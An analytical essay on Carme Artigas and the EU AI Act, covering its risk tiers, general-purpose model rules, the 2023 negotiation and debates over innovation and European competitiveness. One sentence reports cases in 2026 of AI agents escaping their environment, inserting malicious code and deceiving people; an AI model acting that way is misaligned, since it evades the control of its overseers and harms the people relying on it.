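# Carme Artigas on AI regulation, innovation and the global reach of the EU AI Act

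## The AI Act and Artigas's part in it

Carme Artigas, a Spanish technology entrepreneur, was Spain's first secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence from January 2020 to December 2023. In her last months in the post, she led the Council's side in the final negotiation of the AI Act. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It takes a risk-based approach, in which a company's legal duties grow with the harm its AI could do, ranging from no duties to a ban. Artigas has defended the law since she was negotiating it, mainly against the complaint that Europe regulates technology it should be building.

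### Career and offices

Artigas came to government from business. Between 1999 and 2003 she ran Ericsson Innova, a private equity fund of the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson. In 2006 she co-founded Synergic Partners, a consultancy that helped companies use very large data sets. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms group, bought the firm at the end of 2015. According to Fundación Euroamérica's *Carme Artigas* (2021), a CV from her time in office, she stayed on as chief executive until Telefónica had fully absorbed it at the end of 2018.

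Her government post was new and was part of the economy ministry. Artigas (2024) called that arrangement a statement of intent in *Del Reglamento Europeo de la IA hacia la necesaria gobernanza global*, an essay for a Spanish law journal. Her office produced a charter of digital rights early on. She also developed a law for start-ups and created an investment fund, the Next Tech Fund. She was thus responsible for both helping technology companies and setting limits on them, and in her later arguments she treats the two as a single task.

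She took on two international roles before she left. From 2023 she co-chaired the United Nations' advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts. Santander's *Carme Artigas* gives 2025 as the end of that role, while South Summit's *Carme Artigas* gives 2024. In October 2023 she also became a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre on science and international affairs, a position she still holds.

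On 7 September 2026 the Spanish private equity firm Nazca (2026) announced her newest post, as an operating partner and chair of its new technology committee. She helps to find, analyse and monitor investments in "deep tech" (young companies built on new science or engineering) and in dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. She now has a professional interest in how European technology companies fare, and some of the companies she assesses may have to comply with the law she negotiated. It is hard to say how this might affect her views on regulation, since an investor might prefer lighter rules while her reputation is tied to the Act, but she had been making her main arguments for about five years before she took the job.

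### Four levels of risk

The Act covers "AI systems", which it defines broadly as machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

A company's duties under the Act depend mostly on what its system is for. A spam filter and a program that sorts job applications may use similar techniques, but the Act puts no duties on the spam filter and heavy ones on the other program, because a mistake there can keep someone from getting a job. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk.

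The Act bans the uses in its top risk tier. These include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics), emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the bulk collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The original law had eight bans, which took effect in February 2025. A 2026 amendment added a ninth, starting in December 2026, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but they may in certain cases, such as searching for a victim of a serious crime.

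The next level holds high-risk systems, and software that ranks CVs for an employer is a good example. The Act allows it on conditions. Before selling it, the provider (the company that develops it) must do the following:

- assess and reduce the risks, and use data good enough to limit discriminatory results;
- make the system log its activity, so that someone can trace a result afterwards;
- document the system for the authorities and explain it to the employer;
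- design it for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure.

The employer, as "deployer", must then keep a person in charge of the system and monitor how it works. Both have to report serious incidents. The same list includes credit scoring, exam marking and the examination of visa applications. A second high-risk category covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys. None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for products.

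The third level, which includes chatbots, carries only transparency duties. People must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The level below covers systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters and AI in video games, and the Act creates no duties for them. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU belong to this lowest level. That share is relevant to arguments about the law's burden, but it does not measure the value of the regulated systems or the cost of compliance.

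The penalties are graded in the same way. Under the December 2023 agreement, a company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching most other obligations is €15 million or 3%. Small companies and start-ups face lower caps.

### Rules for general-purpose models

Grading by use is hard to apply to the models behind today's chatbots, because the same model can write a poem, summarise a contract and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will ask for. The Act calls this a general-purpose AI model, defined as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. During the negotiations most people said "foundation model". A separate chapter of the Act places duties directly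 on the company that provides such a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, in the Act's current wording, the basic duties of every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture available to all, are exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary.

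A stricter tier applies to models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, ties this to the "high-impact capabilities" of a model and to effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Providers of these models have four further duties:

- test the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
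- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The open-source exemption stops at this tier.

The Act uses the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy for deciding which models belong in this tier. If it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in the tier itself, based on criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data and the number of business users. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before the model exists, but better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. The negotiators knew this and obliged the Commission to adjust the figure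 as technology changes. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the threshold is under review.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission has endorsed. Those that don't sign it must show compliance another way. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.

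### The negotiation

The Commission proposes an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the 27 member states sit, each take a position on the proposal and must then agree on the same text. They usually do so in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. The member states take six-month turns presiding over the Council, and the presiding country negotiates on behalf of all of them. Spain presided from July to December 2023, and Artigas led its work on the AI Act.

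The Commission had published its proposal, which already graded AI systems by risk, on 21 April 2021. Artigas remembers that industry and other countries were condescending and thought the Europeans were "killing innovation" again. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI became a subject of everyday conversation. The Council adopted its common position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Artigas thinks ChatGPT's release proved the Europeans right. But the 2021 proposal had no developed rules for models of that kind, so the negotiators had to add them late.

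Four trilogues between June and October 2023 settled the easier matters, including the measures to support innovation and the method for classifying systems as high-risk. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note from the presidency to the member states' ambassadors, lists the remaining issues as general-purpose models, the governance of the law, and the bans together with the rules for police. On 29 November and 1 December the ambassadors gave the Spanish presidency a revised mandate, which Artigas took into the fifth and last trilogue.

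The negotiation began on Wednesday 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December. By Artigas's account it took 38 hours, the first 27 of them without a break. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) gives 37 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, counted a little over 37 hours in two sittings, the first lasting 22 hours, from Wednesday afternoon until one o'clock on Thursday. Her 27 hours do not fit that timetable, but the difference is not important.

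The Parliament largely got its way in the first sitting, on general-purpose models. The final text has binding rules for them, although France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead. The computation threshold was a compromise. The Council's mandate had put it at 10^26 operations, while the Parliament had wanted it below the final 10^25. The governments did better in the second sitting, on the Friday. They secured exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in some cases, with prior authorisation, and an emergency procedure that lets police deploy a high-risk tool before it has passed its assessment. Systems exclusively for military or defence purposes stayed outside the law. Artigas often presents the Act as a law about rights, but on police powers she was negotiating for the side that wanted fewer restrictions.

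In the Council's press release, which IEU Monitoring carried, she said the negotiators had kept "an extremely delicate balance" between promoting AI and respecting fundamental rights. She left office that month. Officials tidied up the text in January 2024, and the ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February. The German economics ministry (BMWK, 2024) welcomed the approval as good for innovation. The remaining steps were formal. The Parliament voted on 13 March, and the Council gave its approval on 21 May, again unanimously, as JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reported. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

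Some of her biographies credit her with securing the Act's approval, which is fair as a description of the last trilogue. She believed that if Spain failed to get a deal during its presidency, there would probably never be one. But the risk levels came from the Commission, and much of the rest came from the Parliament or from governments whose instructions she had to follow. In the second half of 2023 she spoke about the Act on behalf of 27 governments, defending a compromise that no one person had designed. Since December 2023 she has spoken for herself and has been free to go further than the Council did. Her 2024 essay appeared under her UN and Harvard titles, with the Spanish post marked as a former one. *Carme Artigas* (Esteban García, 2026), an interview from October of that year, introduced her as a Harvard researcher and a partner at Nazca.

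She makes three main arguments for the law, all already in the 2024 essay. She argues that a legislature can regulate AI to protect fundamental rights without killing innovation, that the Act does not put European companies at a competitive disadvantage, and that it gives the rest of the world a model to follow. She calls this model a moral standard as well as a legal and technical one.

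## Her argument that regulating by risk protects rights without stopping innovation

Artigas has built up this argument over about five years, in interviews, speeches and her 2024 essay. It has four premises:

1. The law governs what people do with AI, not the technology itself. Artigas wrote in 2024 that the EU was the first region in the world to legislate "the uses of AI".
2. Legal duties fall only on the riskier uses, so most developers stay free. Where an algorithm suits everyone concerned, "maybe we don't even need to regulate it", she told del Amo, in *Spain will be a paradise for 'start-ups'*, an interview that seems to date from 2021.
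3. Clear rules make people confident enough to use AI on a large scale. In late November 2024 she described the Act's main objective as "giving certainty to the citizens to enable massive adoption", according to Science|Business' *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024).
4. The law can keep up with the technology, because the Commission can update it through what EU law calls delegated and implementing acts. This is also in the 2024 essay.

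Her conclusion in the essay, that one can regulate "without killing innovation", is modest, because a law can slow innovation a good deal without killing it. She also accepts that rules can go too far. She mentions in the essay that some of the people who put pressure on the negotiators wanted to "overprotect by limiting innovation". In the earlier interview she said that "you cannot over-regulate something that has yet to be developed", but also that nobody should let technology run free as in the Wild West. In her statement on the December 2023 deal, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, she claimed there was an "extremely delicate balance" between boosting innovation and "fully respecting the fundamental rights of our citizens", which suggests that the two aims can conflict.

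Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, is blunter about how regulation limits innovation. "Any rule is a constraint," he said in IESE's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (2024). He thinks regulation can help innovators by giving them guidance, but not always. The United States tends to let companies go ahead and leaves the courts to deal with the damage, while Europe tries to prevent the damage and may lose some innovation by doing so. On this view, which Artigas's wording allows, the dispute is about how much the law constrains innovation and what Europeans gain in return.

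### One start-up with two products

Imagine a start-up with a dozen employees that sells two products to other companies. One recommends goods to visitors of an online shop, and the other reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Under the Act, the two products carry these duties:

| | Product recommender | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Minimal | High |
| Before sale | No duties under the Act | Reduce risks, check the training data, write the documentation, build in logging and human oversight, assess the system against the requirements |
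| After sale | No duties under the Act | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| The customer | No duties under the Act | Keep a person in charge, monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| Start of the duties | None | December 2027 |

The start-up can start selling the recommender at once. As a minimal-risk system, it need only comply with existing law, according to the European Commission. For a recommender, that includes data protection and consumer law. If the start-up added a chat window, it would also have to make sure that shoppers knew they were talking to a machine. The Act bans some manipulative techniques, but an ordinary recommender falls well outside that ban. Fundación Pablo VI's *Síntesis de la sesión del 14 de marzo de 2024* (2024) summarises a seminar at which the AI ethics specialist Idoia Salazar listed subliminal and deceptive techniques among the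 forbidden uses.

The CV tool requires considerable work from the start-up. Past hiring decisions are the obvious training data, and if the companies in the data mostly hired men, the tool may learn to favour men. The start-up has to check for this bias, correct it and record what it did. It must also explain the tool well enough for a recruiter to understand a ranking and overrule it. The negotiators added an exemption for systems that are unlikely to cause serious harm, so a program that only puts CVs into a uniform layout might avoid these duties, but one that ranks people would not.

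In the interview with del Amo, Artigas gave a reason for the difference. She asked why anyone should open the black box if supplier and customer are happy and there is "no risk of discrimination". The start-up and the employer may both be happy with the CV tool, but a mistake harms the rejected applicant, who had no part in the sale and may never learn that a program was involved.

### Uses and models

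EU law sometimes regulates a technique itself. Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular para innovar?*, gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing method. EU rules have treated plants edited in this way as genetically modified organisms, which brings strict requirements on risk assessment and traceability. For most AI systems, by contrast, the duties depend on the system's purpose, and Artigas also finds the moral point of the law in this focus on purpose. She wrote in 2024 that Europe was telling the world what its citizens do not accept AI doing, even where it is technically possible, and she repeated the point to Esteban García in October 2026.

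Three weeks before the last trilogue, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, used this principle to argue that the negotiators should not regulate AI models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote (quoted in Willison (2023)). Mensch compared AI models to the programming language C. Criminals can write malware in C, but governments ban malware and protect networks rather than regulate the language. He argued that language models are a more abstract tool for programming computers, and that nothing in their behaviour justifies treating them differently.

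Mistral had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Artigas's own premise gives grounds for the objection. If the harm lies in the use and a model has no particular use, it seems to follow that the law should wait until somebody builds a product.

The comparison with C fails because a programming language does nothing until a programmer writes something in it, whereas a model may produce working malware for anyone who asks in plain English. Its developer can test for that before release. Mensch's claim about how models behave is also less credible now. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, pointed to cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

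The other reply is about cost. Days after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that exempting models would shift the work of making them safe to the companies that build on them. Each company would then have to fix the same fault in its own product, which would cost more in total than fixing it once in the model. If the start-up builds its CV tool on another company's model, it depends on that company to say what the model can and cannot do, and it probably has no way to retrain it.

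These replies justify rules for models, but not the claim that the law governs only uses. The Council of the EU announced in December 2023 that foundation models would have to meet transparency duties before going on the market, when most customers have not yet decided how to use them. Whether a model falls into the stricter tier depends on how much computation went into training it, rather than on its use. Mazzini told IESE that the negotiators had to separate the two tiers very quickly and that computing power was "the only somewhat clear criterion". One can still call this regulation by risk, since the most capable models can do the most damage, but it is not regulation by use. When Artigas wrote in 2024 that Europe had legislated the uses of AI, she had already negotiated a chapter that regulates the models themselves.

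Hacker thought that chapter was too weak. By his count, in December 2023 only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models were above the threshold of 10^25 operations, although models a tenth of that size already posed serious safety and security risks. Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small model that matched or beat the older GPT-3.5 on many tests. Hacker took this as a sign that developers were learning to make smaller models more capable.

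### How heavy the duties are

The Act imposes no duties on most AI systems, and Commission officials say the duties on the rest are manageable. At the start-up forum where Artigas spoke in November 2024, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said that the Act affects "only a really limited number of companies" and consists mainly of self-assessment. Science|Business quotes her as saying that even providers of high-risk systems mostly "have to document what they are doing", which any serious data scientist in a sensitive field would do anyway.

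Mazzini, by contrast, says that most of the Act's provisions concern high-risk systems and that these impose the greatest burden on companies. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), accusing the Act of overregulation and of excessive demands on these systems. Neither criticism contradicts Sioli's point about numbers, because a law can place heavy demands on the few companies it affects while leaving nearly everyone else alone.

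Her point about serious data scientists also supports her argument less than she needs. If careful developers already do all this, the law adds little work for them and hardly changes what they make. Any extra protection has to come from changing what careless developers do, but they have the most work to do and, under self-assessment, judge the result themselves. When del Amo asked about the widely criticised internal audits in the Commission's draft, Artigas answered that "we need an independent organization to audit the algorithms". She admitted that she did not yet dare to say how such audits should work, because nobody fully understands some of the mechanisms. The final law leaves the provider of a CV-screening tool to assess its own product before selling it.

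She has also relied on these duties to take the place of some bans. The Parliament came to the 2023 negotiations with a long list of uses to ban, and the Council pressed for some of them to count as high-risk instead. Artigas defended the change, saying it "does not mean that one can do whatever one wants", as ensegundos.do (2023) reported. The high-risk duties therefore have to protect people well enough to replace a ban without deterring start-ups. They may do both, but they will not apply until December 2027, so this is untested.

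Hacker cites a study that puts compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations, and concludes that sensible rules do not deter innovation. The percentage is small because companies that train large models spend so much on development. It does not carry over to the CV tool, because documentation work does not shrink in proportion to the size of the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance takes €30,000 worth of an employee's time. That is 0.1% of development costs for a company that has spent €30 million on its product, but 10% for a start-up that has spent €300,000.

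The negotiators knew about this problem, and the December 2023 deal lowered the maximum fines for small firms, eased some of their documentation requirements and promised them other support. Mazzini told IESE that this approach was not "bold enough" and that the law could, for instance, have exempted some companies from certain rules until they reached a given size. But a small firm can do as much damage as a large one with a CV tool, so such an exemption would have removed some of the protection that Artigas cares about.

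### Spain's sandbox

Artigas's practical answer for companies like this is the regulatory sandbox, where they test a system under a regulator's supervision. Around 2021 she told del Amo that Spain was about to agree with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to try out the future AI rules with industry and find out "what works and what does not". She said that legislators sometimes write a very good regulation that has nothing to do with what industry can do. No other country had volunteered, so she was sure that Spain would be chosen.

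This is a sensible admission for a legislator, and it fits her background in business. It also changes the argument a little, because if good drafting cannot guarantee workable rules, whether the Act stops innovation depends partly on what supervisors do after its adoption.

The Act offers sandboxes across the EU, where companies develop and test their systems with advice from the authorities. Small firms get priority. A company that follows the advice and still breaks a rule avoids a fine. The 2023 deal also allowed tests in real conditions, with safeguards. Our start-up could try its CV tool on actual applications at a willing employer and learn what the supervisor expects before it has many customers.

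A sandbox does not reduce companies' duties, however. Justo Hidalgo, head of AI at the Spanish digital business association Adigital, supports the idea. His *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* (2026) says that a sandbox "does not relax the rules" but improves the support companies get. In July 2026 he called for a common European system of sandboxes, so that supervisors also learn from the tests, and he thought Spain could help design it.

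Supervisors also have to spend time on every system they admit to a sandbox, which limits how many start-ups they can help. Written guidance reaches more start-ups. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a beginners' guide, *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA*, which covers the high-risk duties, their dates and the assessment before sale. Founders can't learn from it whether a particular data set is good enough, but supervisors can answer that kind of question in a sandbox.

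### Certainty and adoption

Artigas also claims that regulation has a benefit. Newsbook reported that in September 2024 she told an industry meeting in Santander that the Act creates certainty and a framework in which people can adopt AI "con tranquilidad" (with peace of mind). Two months later she complained that "nobody is using AI mainstream, no single important industry". Sioli agreed with her that regulation creates trust and that trust stimulates innovation.

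A rule can make citizens more confident that a system will treat them fairly while leaving companies unsure how to comply with it. Artigas mostly talks about citizens, but in the example the employer decides whether to buy the CV tool, and applicants have little say.

The figures she uses give her argument little support. In Santander she said that 55% of American industry and 77% of Chinese industry used AI, compared with 15% of European companies. Newsbook gives no source for these numbers, and they may not measure the same thing in each place. If they are roughly right, her later remark that no important industry used AI in earnest was an exaggeration, and American companies seem to have taken up AI much faster than European ones without a law like the Act. Mass adoption evidently doesn't require the kind of certainty the Act offers, although that certainty might still help in Europe,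 where people may be more cautious.

Science|Business reported that only 8% of EU companies used AI in 2023, a share Sioli wanted to raise to three quarters. In autumn 2026 the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, still put European deployment behind that of the United States, according to *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA* (Alameda Castillo, 2026). It would be unfair to blame the Act for a gap that existed before it. But supporters also cannot credit the high-risk rules with much of any rise in adoption so far, because companies do not yet have to follow them. A better test would be whether employers and banks in the EU take up the regulated tools faster after December 2027, compared with similar firms elsewhere.

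Artigas herself has offered other explanations for slow adoption. In the interview with del Amo, she said that 43% of Spaniards lacked basic digital skills and that small firms had captured only 9% of the country's online trade, which had grown sharply during the pandemic. Her remedies were training and public money, including a €4.75 billion plan to digitise small firms. She also defended Radar Covid, the government's contact-tracing app. Only half of the regions had adopted it, and about 18% of people in those regions used it. She concluded that the problem was "cultural" and that the government should have run a large information campaign. If skills, money and habits hold adoption back this much, legal certainty can solve only part of the problem.

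Uuk reports that Virkkunen was still making this argument in the autumn of 2026, saying that innovation depends on trust and that the right kind of regulation builds it. The claim is plausible, particularly for products that can seriously harm people, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, and repeating it since 2024 has not made it better supported.

### Keeping up with the technology

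Artigas expects the AI Act to "stand the test of time" because the Commission can update it through delegated and implementing acts. A delegated act lets the Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, though the Parliament or the Council can object. An implementing act lets it settle the details of how everyone should apply the law. Neither requires the years of negotiation that the AI Act took.

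The Commission can use these powers to change the computation threshold for models with systemic risk, which Mazzini calls crucial to making the law last. It can also add uses to the high-risk list in fields the list already covers. It cannot write a new ban, change the basic definition of AI or move the dates when duties begin. As Raposo notes, the EU needed a new law in 2026 to add its ninth ban and postpone the high-risk duties, and the Parliament adopted it that June.

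The release of ChatGPT shows how much this limit matters. Negotiators could add a chapter on such models only because they were still working on the Act when ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had released it a year after the Act's adoption, the Commission could hardly have created that chapter by delegated act. Mazzini told IESE that in the EU the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law, and that its slowness compared with the technology will remain, in some respects, "an unsolved issue". He also sees a trade-off between legal certainty today and flexibility later, which complicates Artigas's argument because she promises both. Each time the Commission updates the Act under its delegated powers, companies have to check again what the law requires of them.

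AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are now testing the Act's approach of regulating uses. In June 2026 Virkkunen said that the Act needs no update for agents because its technology-neutral rules already apply, while Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) warned that the law could fall behind what they can do. In the case of the start-up's CV tool, Virkkunen is right, and the approach works well, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use whether an agent or an older program does it. But a general-purpose agent might answer a manager's email, book a flight and draw up a shortlist of candidates, even though nobody bought it as hiring software. It is then hard to say who chose the high-risk use and when the duties begin.

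## Her answer to the charge that the Act handicaps European firms

Since 2023, critics in Europe have charged that the AI Act makes European companies lose ground to American and Chinese ones. This is narrower than the charge that the Act harms innovation in general, since a law can leave most innovation alone and still put one group of companies at a disadvantage. If the Act slowed every AI company in the world equally, it would reduce innovation without handicapping anyone. Even light duties, however, could be a handicap if only European companies had to bear them. The dispute is therefore about who bears the burden, and whether European companies would be doing better without it.

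### What the critics said

In June 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter against the Parliament's draft. They warned that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and that heavy rules for foundation models could drive innovative companies abroad and make investors withdraw.

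In November France, Germany and Italy took up this worry in the Council and pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told a start-up event in Paris on 17 November that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and should apply to uses rather than technologies, as AFP reported in Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). Mensch was making the same argument for Mistral, and DataEthics.eu's *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* credits the company with leading Macron to oppose parts of the draft. Mistral was less than a year old and already valued at an estimated two billion euros.

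Some experts thought strict rules would help Europe. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, an article in Le Monde, Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other AI specialists argued that the Act had to regulate generative AI explicitly, and that giving up on an ambitious law would weaken Europe's historic position.

The final deal included binding rules for models, and three days later, on 11 December 2023, Macron criticised it in a speech in Toulouse. He called it "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*. He said that Europe was already very far from the Chinese and the Americans, and that the British would not have these restrictions. Računalniške novice's *Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder innovation* quotes him as saying that Europe could choose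 to regulate "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He said that if Europe lost leaders or pioneers because of the rules, it would have to revisit the rules.

The worry is that, besides paying compliance costs, an AI company that falls behind early may lose the customers, engineers and investors it would need to catch up. Even a short delay can therefore do lasting harm while a market is taking shape. A government that loosens a rule later can't easily bring back a company that has left.

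Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made a more specific criticism in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness. Science|Business quotes him as calling the Act's ambitions "commendable" but warning of overlaps and possible inconsistencies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He saw a risk that uncertainty about the rules would exclude European companies from early AI innovations, and that European researchers and developers would carry heavier burdens. The start-up with the CV-screening tool, for example, may need sensitive data about applicants to check the tool for bias. The GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Act allows it under certain conditions, but the start-up has to work out how the two laws apply together.

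In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, sent the Commission a second open letter. They complained of unclear and overlapping EU rules and asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### "An absolute lie"

Artigas gave her best-known answer in late November 2024 at the forum of the Europe Startup Nations Alliance. She said it was an "absolute lie" that the Act was killing innovation and rejected the accusation that it was pushing companies to set up abroad. Science|Business reported that she blamed the United States for promoting this story, which she called "not innocent at all", and complained that European start-ups were "buying that narrative". She said the aim of the story was "to disincentivise investment in Europe and make our start-ups cheaper to buy".

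Her theory is that investors who believe European law will hold a start-up back offer less for its shares, and a founder short of money may then accept a low bid from an American company. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, agreed that American technology companies have an interest in spreading this belief. He told Science|Business that they know Europe has a lot of talent and sometimes buy into companies that use it, "Mistral being the best example".

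But a critic's motive does not show that the criticism is false. American buyers would gain from low prices whether the Act really burdened start-ups or investors only believed that it did. The theory also doesn't explain the main European critics. The French government gains nothing when foreigners buy French start-ups cheaply, and Draghi was writing about how to make Europe more competitive. Americans do repeat the criticism. Finger, who argued in the journal Intereconomics in 2025 that the Act makes it harder for European businesses to compete, quotes Barack Obama's former chief technology officer, Aneesh Chopra, as saying "Europe confuses me." But European executives had already made the charge in writing in June 2023.

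Artigas's reply that it is a lie that the Act is "killing innovation" answers only the version of the charge that is easiest to rebut. Hoos takes roughly the view that innovation will survive but the Act will leave European companies worse off than their rivals. He found a "kernel of truth" in the story and feared "a really negative impact on certain parts of the AI ecosystem". He suggested that the EU reassure companies by setting up the European AI Research Council that the Commission's president had promised, which would pool resources as CERN does for particle physics. He complained that the Commission had had six years to carry out an AI strategy and had produced only a law, which it had not yet properly implemented.

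Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, had already given Macron a more careful reply in the Financial Times. PYMNTS reports that she thought the Act would enhance innovation and research by creating "predictability and legal certainty in the market when things are put to use". According to ANSA (2024), she also acknowledged that European companies had disadvantages in AI, such as less access to venture capital, and said that Europe needed investment and people who would use the technology as well as regulation.

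Vestager answers the charge better than Artigas does because she admits the gap and gives another cause for it, so critics have to show that the Act widens the gap. The weak point of her answer is legal certainty. Draghi complained later that year that companies lacked it.

### Why companies go to San Francisco

Clark Parsons, who runs the European Startup Network, told Science|Business that European AI companies were leaving London and Paris "almost weekly" for San Francisco. He said they moved for far more capital, customers willing to try new products early, the best cluster of talent and better chances of being acquired or going public, and he did not blame regulation.

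His mention of London supports Artigas's case more than anything in her own speech. Britain is outside the EU, and Macron had named it as a rival free of the new restrictions. If companies leave London for California as they leave Paris, something other than the Act must be drawing many of them. Moving also would not free them from the Act unless they gave up European customers, because an American company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

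The timing also supports her argument. When Parsons spoke, none of the Act's duties applied yet, not even the bans. But companies may leave because of rules they expect. Parsons said the Act tried to take "a light touch", but that compared with the absence of regulation in the United States it "is still regulation in the eyes of the tech community". He thought it was too early to know whether the rules would harm innovation. If founders and investors act on an exaggerated idea of the law, the exaggeration itself does damage, so Artigas was right to worry about the "battle of the narrative".

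Parsons criticised the EU's priorities, asking why Europe had fixed an unregulated AI market before fixing the way it finances innovation. He said the choice "might end up costing us 20 years of future AI industry marginalisation". The Act doesn't stop anyone from reforming capital markets, so his complaint is about what European politicians chose to do first.

Several analysts agree with Parsons about the causes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says the real obstacles are persistent underfunding, siloed markets and reliance on infrastructure from outside the EU. In Stanford HAI's *Europe’s Innovation Pivot*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that researchers and start-ups lack the computing power to train advanced models and that investment is fragmented. Europe has more than 7,000 AI start-ups and about €10 trillion in household bank savings, but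 little of that money reaches technology companies. The EU's response includes new computing centres in thirteen member states and a plan for a "savings and investment union".

Virkkunen enforces the Act, so she has reason to look for other causes. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Artificial intelligence* lists similar causes: too little investment, an unfinished single market, weak appeal to European talent and a shortage of data. But it adds "a regulatory jungle that is not always easy to understand". This phrase refers to many laws, so it supports Draghi's complaint about overlaps more than it supports the charge against the AI Act alone.

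The figures that critics use do not separate the Act's effect from these other causes. Finger compared market values and found that the ten largest American AI companies were worth about 19 times as much as the ten largest European ones. But the American companies built most of that lead before the EU had an AI law.

An executive interviewed in AI Magazine (2026) says that four in ten start-ups, and more than half of the fastest-growing ones, would consider leaving Europe if it does not solve their problems. Considering a move is much easier than making one, so the number that leave is probably a good deal lower. The first two of the executive's three remedies are to make the public sector a leading buyer of AI and to improve access to growth capital, which again suggests that customers and money matter more than the Act.

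The Act may still add to the gap, even if access to capital explains most of it, and the extra work is hardest for companies that already struggle to raise money. But the evidence that the Act pushes companies abroad, a charge Artigas rejected in 2024, is weak.

### The same duties for American rivals

Suppose the start-up with the CV-screening tool is in Valencia and has a rival of the same size in Texas. Both must meet the same requirements for any sale to a European employer. The Act gives the American company no advantage on that sale, which is the best reply to the claim that the law burdens only Europeans.

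The reply does not cover how the two companies grow. The Valencian start-up will probably look for its first customers nearby, and once the high-risk duties apply, it will have to meet those duties before it can sell to any of these customers. The Texan one can sell at home first, improve the tool with what it learns and enter Europe later with more money and staff. Parsons's point about early customers also applies, because a start-up needs a few willing buyers before it can do much else. The Valencian company therefore faces a modest version of what Macron feared. It could start in the United States instead, since the Act does not regulate sales there, but that would mean building a business far from home.

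Company size also matters, because the same paperwork takes a far larger share of a small company's budget, as the earlier example with invented figures showed. The largest American companies can spread the cost over huge sales, while European AI companies are mostly smaller. Raposo writes that uncertainty also tends to favour "those with enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it". Equal duties can therefore weigh more heavily on European companies because they are smaller, but a small Texan company would have the same difficulty.

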